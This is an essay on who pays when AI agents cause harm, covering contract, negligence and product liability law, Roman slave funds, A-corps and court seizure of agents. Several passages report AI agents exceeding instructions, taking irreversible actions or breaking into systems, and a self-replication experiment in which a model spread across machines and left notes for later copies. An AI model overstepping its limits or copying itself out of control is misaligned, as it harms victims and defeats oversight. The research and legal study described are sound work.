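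The airline was blaming something that owned no property, and neither American nor English law treats an AI system as a legal person. Anyone harmed by an AI agent therefore has to find a person or company to sue. As in Rome, the victim's chances depend partly on whether the harm arose from a contract.

### When an agent makes a deal

The UN trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Under it, a contract can be valid even if no human reviewed what the software did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the software's actions are attributed to whoever uses it to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected.

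Suppose a school's AI purchasing agent orders 3,000 chairs instead of 300. The order normally binds the school. An optional provision protects the school if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or should have known, that the school did not expect it. If bound, the school owes the whole price, just as a Roman owed the full debt when a slave managing his shop made a contract. A separate fund for the agent would therefore add little unless the school was insolvent.

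The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and it does not cover injuries to strangers. It also does not help a seller who cannot find out whose agent placed the order.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, does not easily fill the gap. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the standard American definition of agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and software cannot agree to anything in the legal sense. Holding an employer liable for an employee's actions also normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and it is hard to say that software has.

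Courts will therefore probably ask whether the deployer authorised what the agent did, according to a law firm's analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). That may be hard to answer. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping site within a few months. The user has plainly authorised buying and selling, but has said nothing about posting fake reviews.

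Agency law has had more success against companies that supply AI. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening candidates, had acted as an agent of the employers who rejected him. The agent in this theory is Workday, a company with money, not its software. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

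### Proving that somebody was careless

Without a contract, a victim usually has to prove negligence. Suppose a company that manages flats in Sacramento uses an AI agent to arrange repairs. The agent misreads an email and cancels a boiler inspection. A month later the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, which puts a tenant's guest in hospital. The building closes for repairs, and the café on the ground floor loses $30,000 of business, although the gas damaged nothing in the café.

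The guest has to prove that the management company or the agent's developer failed to take reasonable care. The management company may reply that it tested the agent thoroughly and checked its work every week. If the court accepts this, she loses her negligence claim against that company, however badly she was hurt.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that companies cannot excuse themselves by saying that an agent was unpredictable. Courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. Companies have been able to read about agents that exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. Blycha and colleagues would extend this reasoning to agents that employees use without permission, because directors ought to know that such use is common.

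Their argument works well against a company that puts an agent in charge of boiler inspections, but less well against the developer of a general-purpose model who has never heard of the building. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a statement on English law in July 2026. It concluded that such developers will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* The guest's best claim may therefore be against the management company, which may have much less money than the developer.

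She must also prove causation. If the inspection would not have found the fault, cancelling the inspection did not cause her injury. If a criminal hacked the agent and cancelled the inspection, the company can argue that the crime broke the link between its conduct and the accident. She would then have to show that poor security, or some other failure of control, contributed to the accident.

The café has a worse problem because its loss is purely financial, like the dockworkers' losses after the Baltimore bridge disaster. English courts are generally as unwilling as American ones to compensate for such losses. Moffatt's loss was also purely financial, but Air Canada owed him, as its customer, a duty to take care over what it told him. The café has no such relationship with the management company.

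### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has removed one possible defence to the guest's claim. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316 added the section, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

So neither the management company nor the developer can defend itself by saying that the agent cancelled the inspection on its own initiative. But both can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The state Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to make this clearer.

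The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted, which seems right. AB 316 does not make anyone liable without fault, so the guest still has to prove her case under California's ordinary rules. A company cannot argue that "the AI did it by itself", but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, and a court could accept that argument on much the same evidence. Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law is more useful against a company that wants to blame its software, as Air Canada did, than against one that took reasonable care.

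### Suing over a defective product

The guest can also sue the developer under product liability law. She can argue that the agent had a defective design or lacked proper safeguards, or that the developer failed to warn people about its limits. Florida's attorney general has made this kind of claim against OpenAI. American law has not settled whether AI counts as a product, a service or something else, so a claimant may first have to persuade the court that the agent is a product.

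The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer and can be liable without having been careless. Member states must put these rules into national law, and they apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) made that date one day earlier. Earlier products, including AI agents, remain under the older law, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

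Suppose the boiler accident happens in Lyon in 2027, with an agent that went on sale that year. The guest has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can rebut either presumption.

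Developers get no special exemption for agents that learn after they go on sale. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm it causes. But the directive also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence for a failure that no researcher had ever seen, but it is less likely to succeed if other laboratories had already published that kind of failure.

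The directive is much less help to businesses. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. The directive excludes data used for work and property used only for work. The café could not use it to recover its $30,000, and Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI.

The deployer is normally not liable under the directive either, because the directive covers those who make and supply products. The management company would count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the agent without the developer's approval before deploying it. Otherwise the guest would have to sue the company for negligence under French law.

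If the developer is outside the EU, the guest can claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative in Europe. If there is neither, she can claim against a company that stored and delivered the product, but an agent used over the internet may not have one. A distributor, or in some cases an online marketplace, becomes liable itself if it cannot name a responsible company within a month. The directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside any business. Farrar gives the example of a model that thousands of developers copy and change, with no single organisation maintaining every version. If one of them builds it into a product and sells it, the guest can sue that seller.

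When nobody can be held liable, or whoever is liable has gone bankrupt, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. But they may not limit what a liable company owes under the directive. A national law that gave each agent a fund and capped a victim's recovery at that fund would therefore break EU law, at least for the injuries the directive covers. A fund that paid victims in addition to what the developer owes would not conflict with this rule.

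### Europe's debate about "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a non-binding resolution on robots. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into that fund. Most of the argument afterwards was about the electronic persons.

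More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots in 2018. They thought Parliament overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that companies were a poor model for robot persons, because people always represent and direct a company. The first objection looks weaker now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems.

An expert group advising the Commission made a better objection in 2019. An electronic person could pay victims only if somebody gave it money. In practice, that sum would cap what victims could recover, and they would try to sue the people behind the robot for the rest. The group concluded that the law should hold existing persons responsible. The group's argument does not depend on how capable robots are, but it would not apply if the law left the people behind the robot fully liable from the start.

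The European Parliament gave up on the idea of electronic persons in October 2020, stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. It proposed that operators of high-risk AI should carry insurance and be liable even when they were not at fault. But it still wanted to cap their liability, at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for damage to property.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a more modest measure, the AI Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to what the AI did. Businesses as well as individuals could have used these rules. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and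 it did so that October. Claims that fall outside the Product Liability Directive now depend on each country's own law, so the café would have to start there.

### Laws that say an AI is not a person

By September 2026, four American states had passed laws against AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026): Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Idaho's law also denied personhood to animals and natural features, and was aimed more at environmentalists and animal rights campaigners than at technology companies. Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise AI as a person. Tennessee's, which became law in April, excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in state statutes, according to FastDemocracy.

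Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Oklahoma HB 3546*, 2026). It reached the Senate's calendar in April, but AI Frontiers did not count it among the laws in September. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has said that a talking donkey would still not be human. The bill was in committee in March, and by November Ohio seemed unlikely to pass any AI regulation before the end of the year (Trau, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

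These laws change little for victims today, since no victim could collect from an AI system before. They mainly stop judges from recognising an AI as a person later. They don't obviously rule out devices like the Roman slave's fund or ship arrest, since neither depended on legal personhood. A state could therefore deny that an agent is a person and still require its deployer to set money aside for claims. A fund that belonged to the agent itself would be harder to create. The newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would expressly forbid AI systems to own property.

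England has left the question open. In July 2025, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper warning that an AI system might cause harm for which "no natural or legal person is liable" (quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). The Commission called legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option that lawmakers would probably consider more often as the technology advanced. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* also reports the Commission's view that it was not clear any existing system was advanced enough to justify this.

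A year later the Jurisdiction Taskforce was more confident, finding that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without special legislation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The two bodies answered different questions. The Taskforce explained how existing private law applies to harm that nobody intended, and its statement does not bind the courts. A victim can still lose a case that the law can handle. For example, the guest in the boiler case has a clear negligence claim but may well lose.

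### Does the law still leave a gap?

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that liability must end with a human being or an existing legal person. They reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are mere tools. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) describes a scheme whose rules depend on how transparent, predictable and closely supervised a system is. For some systems a victim would have to prove fault, for others the company would be liable without fault, and some uses would be banned.

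Adrian McCullagh agrees that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, but he doesn't think existing law is enough. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), he finds that victims of hacked AI systems may have no remedy, because the crime makes it harder to blame the developer or deployer. He suggests liability without fault or compulsory insurance, either of which would make an existing company or its insurer pay.

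Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further, arguing that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful so that the law can hold them accountable. AI Frontiers treats this as a serious option for future agents, since it may be hard to prove that any particular human was at fault for what those agents do. But it accepts that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, and that liability without fault might deal with the harm they cause.

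That concession matters because liability without fault would let the guest collect from the management company and its insurer without a new defendant. The café would instead need a change to the rule on financial losses. Unless the law let it claim for those losses, an agent's fund would not help it.

The claim that nobody may be able to find the right company is harder to answer. Blycha and colleagues call this problem part of a "legal attribution gap". Technical systems can confirm that an agent had permission to enter an account, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Blycha and colleagues also worry that liability without fault would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

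Blycha and colleagues would keep liability with existing persons. They would register every agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company, and let businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. If a careless but honest company deployed an agent that caused harm, the register could save the victim months of searching for the agent's owner. But a criminal has no reason to register his agent, and Blycha and colleagues worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves.

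## Could an AI agent have a fund of its own to pay claims?

A victim can use a register to find out whom to sue, but the company may have no money. In SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), Andrew Katz, an English technology lawyer and former programmer, proposed a register that would deal with both problems. He based it on the peculium, the fund that a Roman slave managed.

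Katz was thinking of programs that traded shares or bid on eBay. Members of a single exchange can agree in advance who pays when a program makes a mistake, but he wanted programs to trade with anyone. The owner of an agent could therefore register it and set aside a fund for it, backed by an insurer or another financial institution. Before dealing with the agent, a seller could look up its owner, the size of its fund and any earlier deals that might use up the fund. In return for registering, the owner would risk only the fund. An owner who did not register would probably be liable for everything the agent did.

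Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, called such a fund a "digital peculium" and discussed it in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). Chesterman quotes his description of the Roman original as a "proto-limited liability company" in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). The fund suited people who disliked the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons, because a robot could have one without owning anything. Izumo reports in *A Study on Digital Specific Property (Digital Peculium)* (2019) that Pagallo later advised against giving AI robots full legal personality in the medium term.

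### The taxi with the dented bumper

Takashi Izumo, a legal scholar in Japan, worked out in more detail how such a fund might operate. In *Digital Specific Property of Robots* (2018), Izumo called it a "chrysalis legal institution", useful until robots become autonomous in the fullest sense.

His main example is a driverless taxi that drives itself to the nearest garage when it detects a fault. Its owner, James, has agreed that Emily's garage may do cheap repairs without asking him. The taxi arrives with a dented bumper that would cost $1,000 to fix. Emily cannot know whether James would call that cheap, because the answer depends on the size of his business, the quality of the taxi and whether he is about to scrap it. She has to contact him every time, which defeats the purpose of automating repairs.

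Suppose James has given the taxi a fund and Emily can check the balance on her phone. If the balance is $500, she knows that he did not plan for a $1,000 repair. If she goes ahead without asking, she normally cannot claim more than the $500. If the balance is $10,000, James has to pay the full $1,000, even if he would never have bothered to fix the dent.

Izumo makes exceptions to this limit. If Emily repairs a broken engine and James puts the taxi back to work, he owes her the whole bill, because he could not have earned anything from the taxi without the repair. The limit also doesn't protect him if he exploits a balance that updates only at midnight to run up several debts in one day, or if he ignores a known security flaw and a hacker drains the fund.

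This is a sensible way to run a garage account, but it would do little for most victims of AI agents. Izumo allows a fund only for a machine with clear physical boundaries, as a slave had a body, and not for software alone. That excludes the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face. His rules also cover only people who do business with the taxi, so a pedestrian it ran over would need some other claim.

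### What would the other Roman remedies add?

Heine and Quintavalla object that writers on AI have concentrated on the peculium and neglected the other Roman remedies. Those remedies could make a large difference. Suppose the management company in Sacramento has given the AI agent that arranges its repairs a fund of $20,000.

The agent hires a heating engineer for $50,000 of work. Arranging repairs is its job, so under the rule for slaves who managed a business, the company owes the engineer the full $50,000, however much is in the fund. The same would apply to a purchase outside the agent's usual job if a manager had specifically ordered it or approved it afterwards.

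The agent then buys $60,000 of advertising for empty flats without being asked. If the advertisements bring in $30,000 of extra rent, the company has gained that much from the deal, so it owes the advertising firm $30,000. The fund covers another $20,000, which leaves the firm $10,000 short. If the advertisements bring in nothing, the firm gets only the $20,000 from the fund.

The full Roman scheme caps the company's liability only for deals that it neither assigned nor approved, and then only for the part of the price from which it did not benefit. Katz's scheme would normally cap liability for everything a registered agent bought. The heating engineer would get $20,000 instead of $50,000, even though the company used the agent to buy exactly that sort of work.

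Heine and Quintavalla would also use the rule on gains when a person and an AI have worked so closely that nobody can tell which made the mistake. The owner who profited would pay the injured party and could then try to recover the money from the developer. Similarly, when pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, they suggest that the owners' gains go into a pool and a court divide it among the customers, much as a Roman owner had to divide a slave's trading stock among creditors. This stretches the Roman rule a long way, since that rule dealt with the debts of one business and not with the profits of several.

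Much would depend on how courts defined the agent's job. A deployer could describe it so narrowly that ordinary purchases became unauthorised and fell under the cap. The Roman emperor who ruled against Titianus Primus dealt with a similar problem by holding an owner responsible for whatever he had let his slave go on doing.

Heine and Quintavalla also weaken their own case by suggesting that lawmakers might reasonably begin with limited liability and leave the more sophisticated rules for later. They hope the people concerned will be able to choose among several remedies. In Rome the creditor chose which claim to bring, but if the deployer of an AI agent could choose instead, it would presumably choose limited liability.

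### Who pays in, and who can take the money out?

Katz expected the insurer to demand a deposit equal to the whole fund at first. As the insurer learned how risky the agent was, it might accept a smaller deposit and an annual fee. An owner who wanted a $50,000 fund might deposit the full amount at first and later keep only $10,000 on deposit, with the insurer promising the other $40,000. This combines two earlier proposals, Giovanni Sartor's for a deposit and Curtis Karnow's for insurance.

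Izumo lets the owner decide how large the fund is. That is acceptable for a garage or a supplier, who can check the balance and refuse the work. But someone an agent injures cannot check the balance beforehand, so a fund for injuries would need a legal minimum.

The number of funds matters as much as their size. Izumo would give each robot its own fund, because an owner who has budgeted $1,000 for each of ten robots could lose far more than he intended if claims against one of them could be paid from all $10,000. But separate funds could leave claimants short, especially if the law extended them to software. An owner could divide a job among a hundred copies of an agent, each with a $1,000 fund. He would have set aside $100,000 in total, but someone who lost $50,000 because of one copy could collect only $1,000. Shipping groups get a similar advantage by putting each ship in its own company.

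Katz noticed that a Roman owner could take the fund back before a creditor won his case, but he left the problem for later. Izumo's proposal would let an owner withdraw money in advance. For example, James might empty the taxi's fund because he plans to scrap the taxi and wants the next garage to call him first. But if he withdraws money at a moment that harms a creditor, even in the few seconds between Emily's check and her payment, he still owes that amount.

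Katz's register might help, because it would record the most that each deal could cost the fund. If a fund holds $50,000 and earlier deals might use up $35,000, the next seller can see that only $15,000 is free. Each entry would disappear when the other party confirmed that it was satisfied or the time for making a claim ran out. The register would protect people only if the owner could not withdraw the reserved $35,000. Nobody can register an accident before it happens, so a fund for injuries would need a minimum balance that the owner could never withdraw.

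A Roman owner could also deduct what the slave owed him before paying other claims. Izumo would prevent this by forbidding owners to lend money to their robots, which is simpler than asking a court to check the owner's accounts.

In Izumo's version the fund still belongs to the owner, so if James went bankrupt, his other creditors, such as his bank, might claim a share of the taxi's money. Katz wanted a "ring-fenced" fund but did not explain how the law would protect it from the owner's creditors. The agent's creditors would be in the same position as the people who supplied a Roman slave, unless a statute gave them first claim on the fund.

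None of these writers says how long a fund should last once its agent is gone. Roman creditors normally had a year to claim after the slave's death or sale. If the fund closed with the agent, an owner could easily avoid claims by deleting the software. A year might be enough for unpaid suppliers, but some people discover an injury much later. A better rule would keep the money in the fund until the ordinary time limit for lawsuits had passed.

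The largest gap is that the fund's main advocates designed it for contracts. Katz deliberately left aside most questions about damage, and he would lift the cap if an agent defrauded someone or supplied dangerous goods that killed or injured a person. Heine and Quintavalla mention liability insurance as a way to pay for harm outside contracts. The guest hospitalized by the boiler would therefore depend on that insurance or the management company's other assets, not on the digital peculium.

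### Spending limits, wallets and insurance in 2026

Technology companies already offer ways to control an agent's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a digital instruction that includes a maximum price. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, provides wallets that an agent can operate within limits its owner sets.

Spending limits reserve no money for anyone, though people may mistake them for a digital peculium. Suppose the Sacramento company lets its agent spend no more than $100 on any purchase. That protects the company against an expensive order. But it doesn't stop the agent from cancelling the boiler inspection, which requires no spending, and it provides no money for the guest's hospital bill, which may come to $400,000.

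A separate wallet at least contains money, but unless the law or a contract provides otherwise, the owner can empty it, the agent can spend it, and a victim has no better claim to it than anyone else. For the wallet to serve as a fund for victims, somebody other than the owner would have to hold part of the money and release it only to pay claims.

Insurance could pay far more than most wallets contain, but insurers have begun to restrict their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury and property damage from a business's general liability policy. If the Sacramento company's insurer had used it, the company might have no insurance to cover the guest's claim.

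Some insurers sell special policies instead. Since 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's of London, has offered cover for claims against businesses whose AI performs worse than expected. That could help a business whose chatbot starts giving many more wrong answers, but it may not help if the chatbot makes only as many mistakes as the insurer expected and one of them injures somebody. A law that required insurance for AI agents would therefore have to specify which harms the policy must cover, and let victims claim directly from the insurer.

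### Is it wrong to borrow from slavery?

Chesterman doubts that anyone should defend a new legal device by appealing to "long discarded laws associated with slavery". Slaves were human beings, and treating them as property was a terrible wrong. He also warns that comparing AI with oppressed people can trivialise the struggle for human rights. For now, he would rather keep the people behind AI systems responsible for potential harm and make them show that they can pay for it, though he does not deny that a legislature could give an AI agent a fund of its own.

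Heine and Quintavalla accept that slaves could think and feel and that AI systems cannot, but reply that they are borrowing only the structure of delegation. A Roman owner let somebody without legal personality make decisions that he could not fully predict, and the law had to divide the resulting risk between him and the people who dealt with the slave. A deployer and its suppliers face the same problem, whether or not the agent has feelings.

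This is a good reply for the rules on liability. A rule that makes an owner pay for what he gained works just as well when software made the deal. But part of the Roman system depended on the slave being human. Many slaves looked after the fund because they hoped to buy their freedom with it, and Katz found it hard to see how such a reward could work for the agents of his time. Heine and Quintavalla concede that Roman lawmakers could take account of a slave's incentives in a way that doesn't apply to AI. The fund could still limit how much creditors could recover, but an agent might not manage it as carefully as a slave saving to buy his freedom.

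Company law already lets people set assets apart and limit what they risk, and the most detailed recent proposal starts there. Anyone who finds the comparison with Roman slaves offensive can therefore argue for a fund without it.

### A company run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to having run the agent that approved the connection.

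Their solution is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Because the money would belong to the A-corp and not to its owner, the owner's personal creditors should not be able to take it, whereas they might be able to take James's fund for the taxi.

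The owner would give a managing agent a secret digital key to sign everything it did for the A-corp. The managing agent could issue more limited credentials to other agents. One copy of the assistant might be allowed to view the network settings but not change them, while another could make purchases of up to $100. A bank or a seller could check each signature against a public register in a fraction of a second. A transaction beyond the agent's permission would fail, like a card payment over the limit.

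Anything an agent did with a valid credential would count as the act of the A-corp. The A-corp could not argue that one of its agents had gone beyond its job, as a Roman shipowner could when his captain agreed to carry marble instead of vegetables. This would help sellers a great deal, but it would help the victim of a break-in less, because an agent that entered someone's system with a stolen password might leave no signature from the A-corp.

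Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that some agents would present false credentials, and that a pedestrian cannot check an agent's credentials before it hits him. They would therefore eventually require agents that act in public to use registered A-corps, and require businesses to check the register before dealing with them. States could build on the registers they already keep for companies. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that people govern through software.

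Shawn Bayern had already argued that American business law allows software to run a company, since the founder of a limited liability company can write an agreement that puts software in control. Lynn LoPucki wanted to ban companies run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mainly to criminals. Arbel and colleagues say he also worried that such companies would move to wherever the rules were weakest. They reply that the A-corp would always have a human owner on record, and that a country could refuse unregistered agents access to its markets and computing power.

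### How much would the A-corp's owner risk?

Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owner's loss to the money in the A-corp. Suppose the owner of the Sacramento management company puts $50,000 into an A-corp that arranges repairs, and the guest's injuries cost $400,000. If no exception applies, the guest can collect at most $50,000 from the A-corp and nothing from its owner.

They give two reasons for this limit. One is that existing law would still hold the owner liable in many cases where a person could have prevented the harm. Where nobody could have prevented it, they think making the owner pay would be unfair and would not deter anyone. The other reason is that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, as it encourages them to start companies.

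The exceptions could matter a great deal. A court could make the owner pay personally if the A-corp had too little money for its business, or if he had mixed its money with his own or used the A-corp to hide a fraud. He would also be liable if he had ordered the wrongful act. Someone who carelessly or deliberately created a dangerous AI system could not escape liability by running it through an A-corp, and might also face criminal charges. An owner who authorised the A-corp to negotiate for him would have to honour the contracts it made, much like a Roman who had authorised his slave's deal.

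The argument about prevention is stronger on deterrence than on compensation, because the guest needs $400,000 of treatment whether or not anyone could have foreseen what the agent did, and the A-corp would leave her to pay $350,000 of it. Encouraging registration is a reason to limit liability while registration is voluntary, but owners would need much less of a reward once the law required it, as Arbel and colleagues eventually want. Arbel and colleagues accept that experience may justify making owners pay more, and that A-corps might even have to lose limited liability altogether.

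They do not say how much money an A-corp must hold. They expect sellers to refuse important deals with an A-corp that looks too poor to pay, but the guest never made a deal with this one. The owner might also take the profits out as dividends and close the A-corp down. American law lets creditors undo some transfers that a debtor makes to escape its debts, and a judge might decide that $50,000 had been too little from the start. Either way, the guest would have to win another argument in court before she could collect the rest. With a compulsory minimum or an insurance policy, the money could have been ready for her.

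## Could an AI agent be seized the way a ship is?

Somebody has to pay into an agent's fund or set up its A-corp, so neither helps much against an agent that nobody is looking after. An admiralty court can sell a ship even if its owner never comes forward. Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind think courts may need a similar power over AI agents.

An AI agent's owner, like a ship's, may be out of reach, especially if the owner has died and the agent keeps running because it pays for its own servers. There may be no obvious developer to sue either, since volunteers in a dozen countries may have written the code. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could then seize the agent's working capital or "arrest" its core software. They do not expect all such agents to be criminal. People might trust an AI system to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it for years after its owner's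 death, until changes in the system or the world led it to do harm.

A simpler rule would require every AI system to have a responsible owner or guardian. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because an owner may deny having foreseen the harm, and one who has died or disappeared cannot answer for it. Liability without fault would deal with the first problem. An owner's disappearance is a better reason to consider treating agents like ships. When an owner dies, rights in the agent normally pass to heirs, but they may not know it exists.

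In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a similar choice. The law could require people to register every agent that enters into contracts and to name a person or company that answers for everything it does. But few legal systems hold anyone liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person that victims can sue in its own name. The agent would then need to control assets that a court could seize, and Hadfield and Koh do not say what those would be.

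Suppose a programmer in Ohio has an agent that tidies up customer databases for small businesses. It collects its fees in cryptocurrency and rents its own servers. She dies, and her family divides her estate without knowing about the agent. Three years later, the agent deletes a dental clinic's patient records. Rebuilding them will cost $200,000, and the agent has $30,000 in its wallet.

### Why ships are easier to catch

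A freighter can be in only one place at a time. Its name and owner are on a public register, and it eventually has to enter a port, where a court officer can board it. The database agent could run in Ohio in the morning and Singapore in the afternoon, or in both at once. As Arbel and colleagues point out, agents can also split and merge, so it may be unclear whether the copy in Singapore is the agent that did the damage.

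In *Guardian Offshore AU Pty Ltd v Saab Seaeye Leopard 1702* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a two-metre underwater vehicle, which is far more tangible than software, counted as a ship. A company with an offshore support ship had a claim against a diving firm that used the vehicle. A court officer fixed an arrest warrant to the vehicle at premises near Perth.

Justice Colvin cancelled the arrest. The vehicle worked on a tether that kept it within 150 metres of its launching frame. It would sink if it came loose, and it travelled between jobs as cargo on a ship. Nobody had registered it as a ship, and it could not leave the country on its own. The arrest would have failed anyway, because the vehicle belonged to a different company with the same director.

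Colvin explained that admiralty courts have long had this power because ships can so easily leave and defeat a legitimate claim. That reason applies well to an AI agent, which can leave far more easily than the diving firm's vehicle could. But Australia's Admiralty Act covers vessels for navigation by water, and even a generous interpretation would not include a database program. A legislature would have to create a new power and specify what the court's officer should seize.

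### What could a court take?

An agent depends on several things, and different people may control them.

| Target | Who controls it | Copies | Resale value | Can a court reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the developer has published them | Easy to make | High for a secret model, none for a published one | The developer's copy, but not every download |
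| Stored memory | Whoever runs the storage, and often the agent itself | Easy to make | Usually low | Yes, through the storage company |
| Wallet | Whoever has the key, or a company that holds the money | The key is easy to copy, but nobody can spend the same money twice | Whatever it contains | Yes, if a company holds the money or someone finds the key |
| Computing account | The hosting company and its customer | An agent may open another | Perhaps some unused credit | Yes, through the hosting company |
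| Credentials | The issuer, and whoever knows the secret | Easy to copy, though the issuer can cancel them | None that a court could lawfully use | Yes, through the issuer |
| Registration | The registrar | None, if the register works | None unless someone else can use it | Yes, through the registrar |

Model weights are the billions of numbers that a developer produces by training a model. If the database agent uses a commercial model over the internet, the weights belong to a company that probably doesn't know the agent exists, and seizing them would cut off all the company's other customers. If the agent uses a published model, anyone can download another copy, so nobody would pay for one the court had seized. Leibo and colleagues leave the underlying model to its developer and treat the agent as what people have added to the model, such as its history, data, tools and connecting code.

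The agent's stored memory might be the best evidence of who set it up. Selling it would raise little money, and a court should not auction the parts that contain information about other businesses' customers. Seizing one copy of the agent would also leave the others running. Blycha and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an openly available model try to spread across a network of eight machines. It reached all eight in four out of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. In the same study, each generation of a self-copying model left notes for the next, and later generations' success rate at getting the model running on new hardware rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. A court that seized one machine would have found the notes, but the other copies might have had them too.

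If a court orders the hosting company to suspend the agent's account, the agent stops, much as a ship does under arrest. But arrest gets claimants paid because the shipowner wants the ship back. Nobody is waiting for the dead programmer's agent to resume work, so suspending its account protects its next customer but doesn't get the clinic paid. The issuer can also cancel the agent's credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, but that wouldn't get the clinic paid either. A court could hardly sell them, because the buyer could then impersonate the agent.

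### Money, names and software that nobody controls

The clinic's best hope is to seize the wallet. Courts in several countries already treat cryptocurrency and similar assets as property, and Blycha and colleagues list a 2025 Act for England and Wales that supports this. They also cite a 2022 Singapore case in which the claimant sued over a digital token, knowing the defendant only by the online name "chefpierre". The US government sues the coins themselves, in cases with titles such as *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*. The proceeds go first to the government, so victims must apply for a share.

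Seizing the coins is harder than suing them, because anyone with the secret key can move them. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. American investigators recovered more than 94,000 of them six years later, after finding the keys in a suspect's online storage account. If the database agent keeps its $30,000 with an exchange, the clinic can ask for an order against the exchange. But if the only key is in the agent's encrypted memory, the clinic may win its case and collect nothing.

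Some new wallets would make a court's job easier. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI终于能自己花钱了* (2026), describes wallets that the internet company Cloudflare announced in August. A customer controls the main account and gives the agent a smaller wallet with a fixed sum in it. A court could then give orders to both the customer and Cloudflare. But the outlet's example of a fixed sum is $10, so seizing the wallet would contribute very little towards $200,000.

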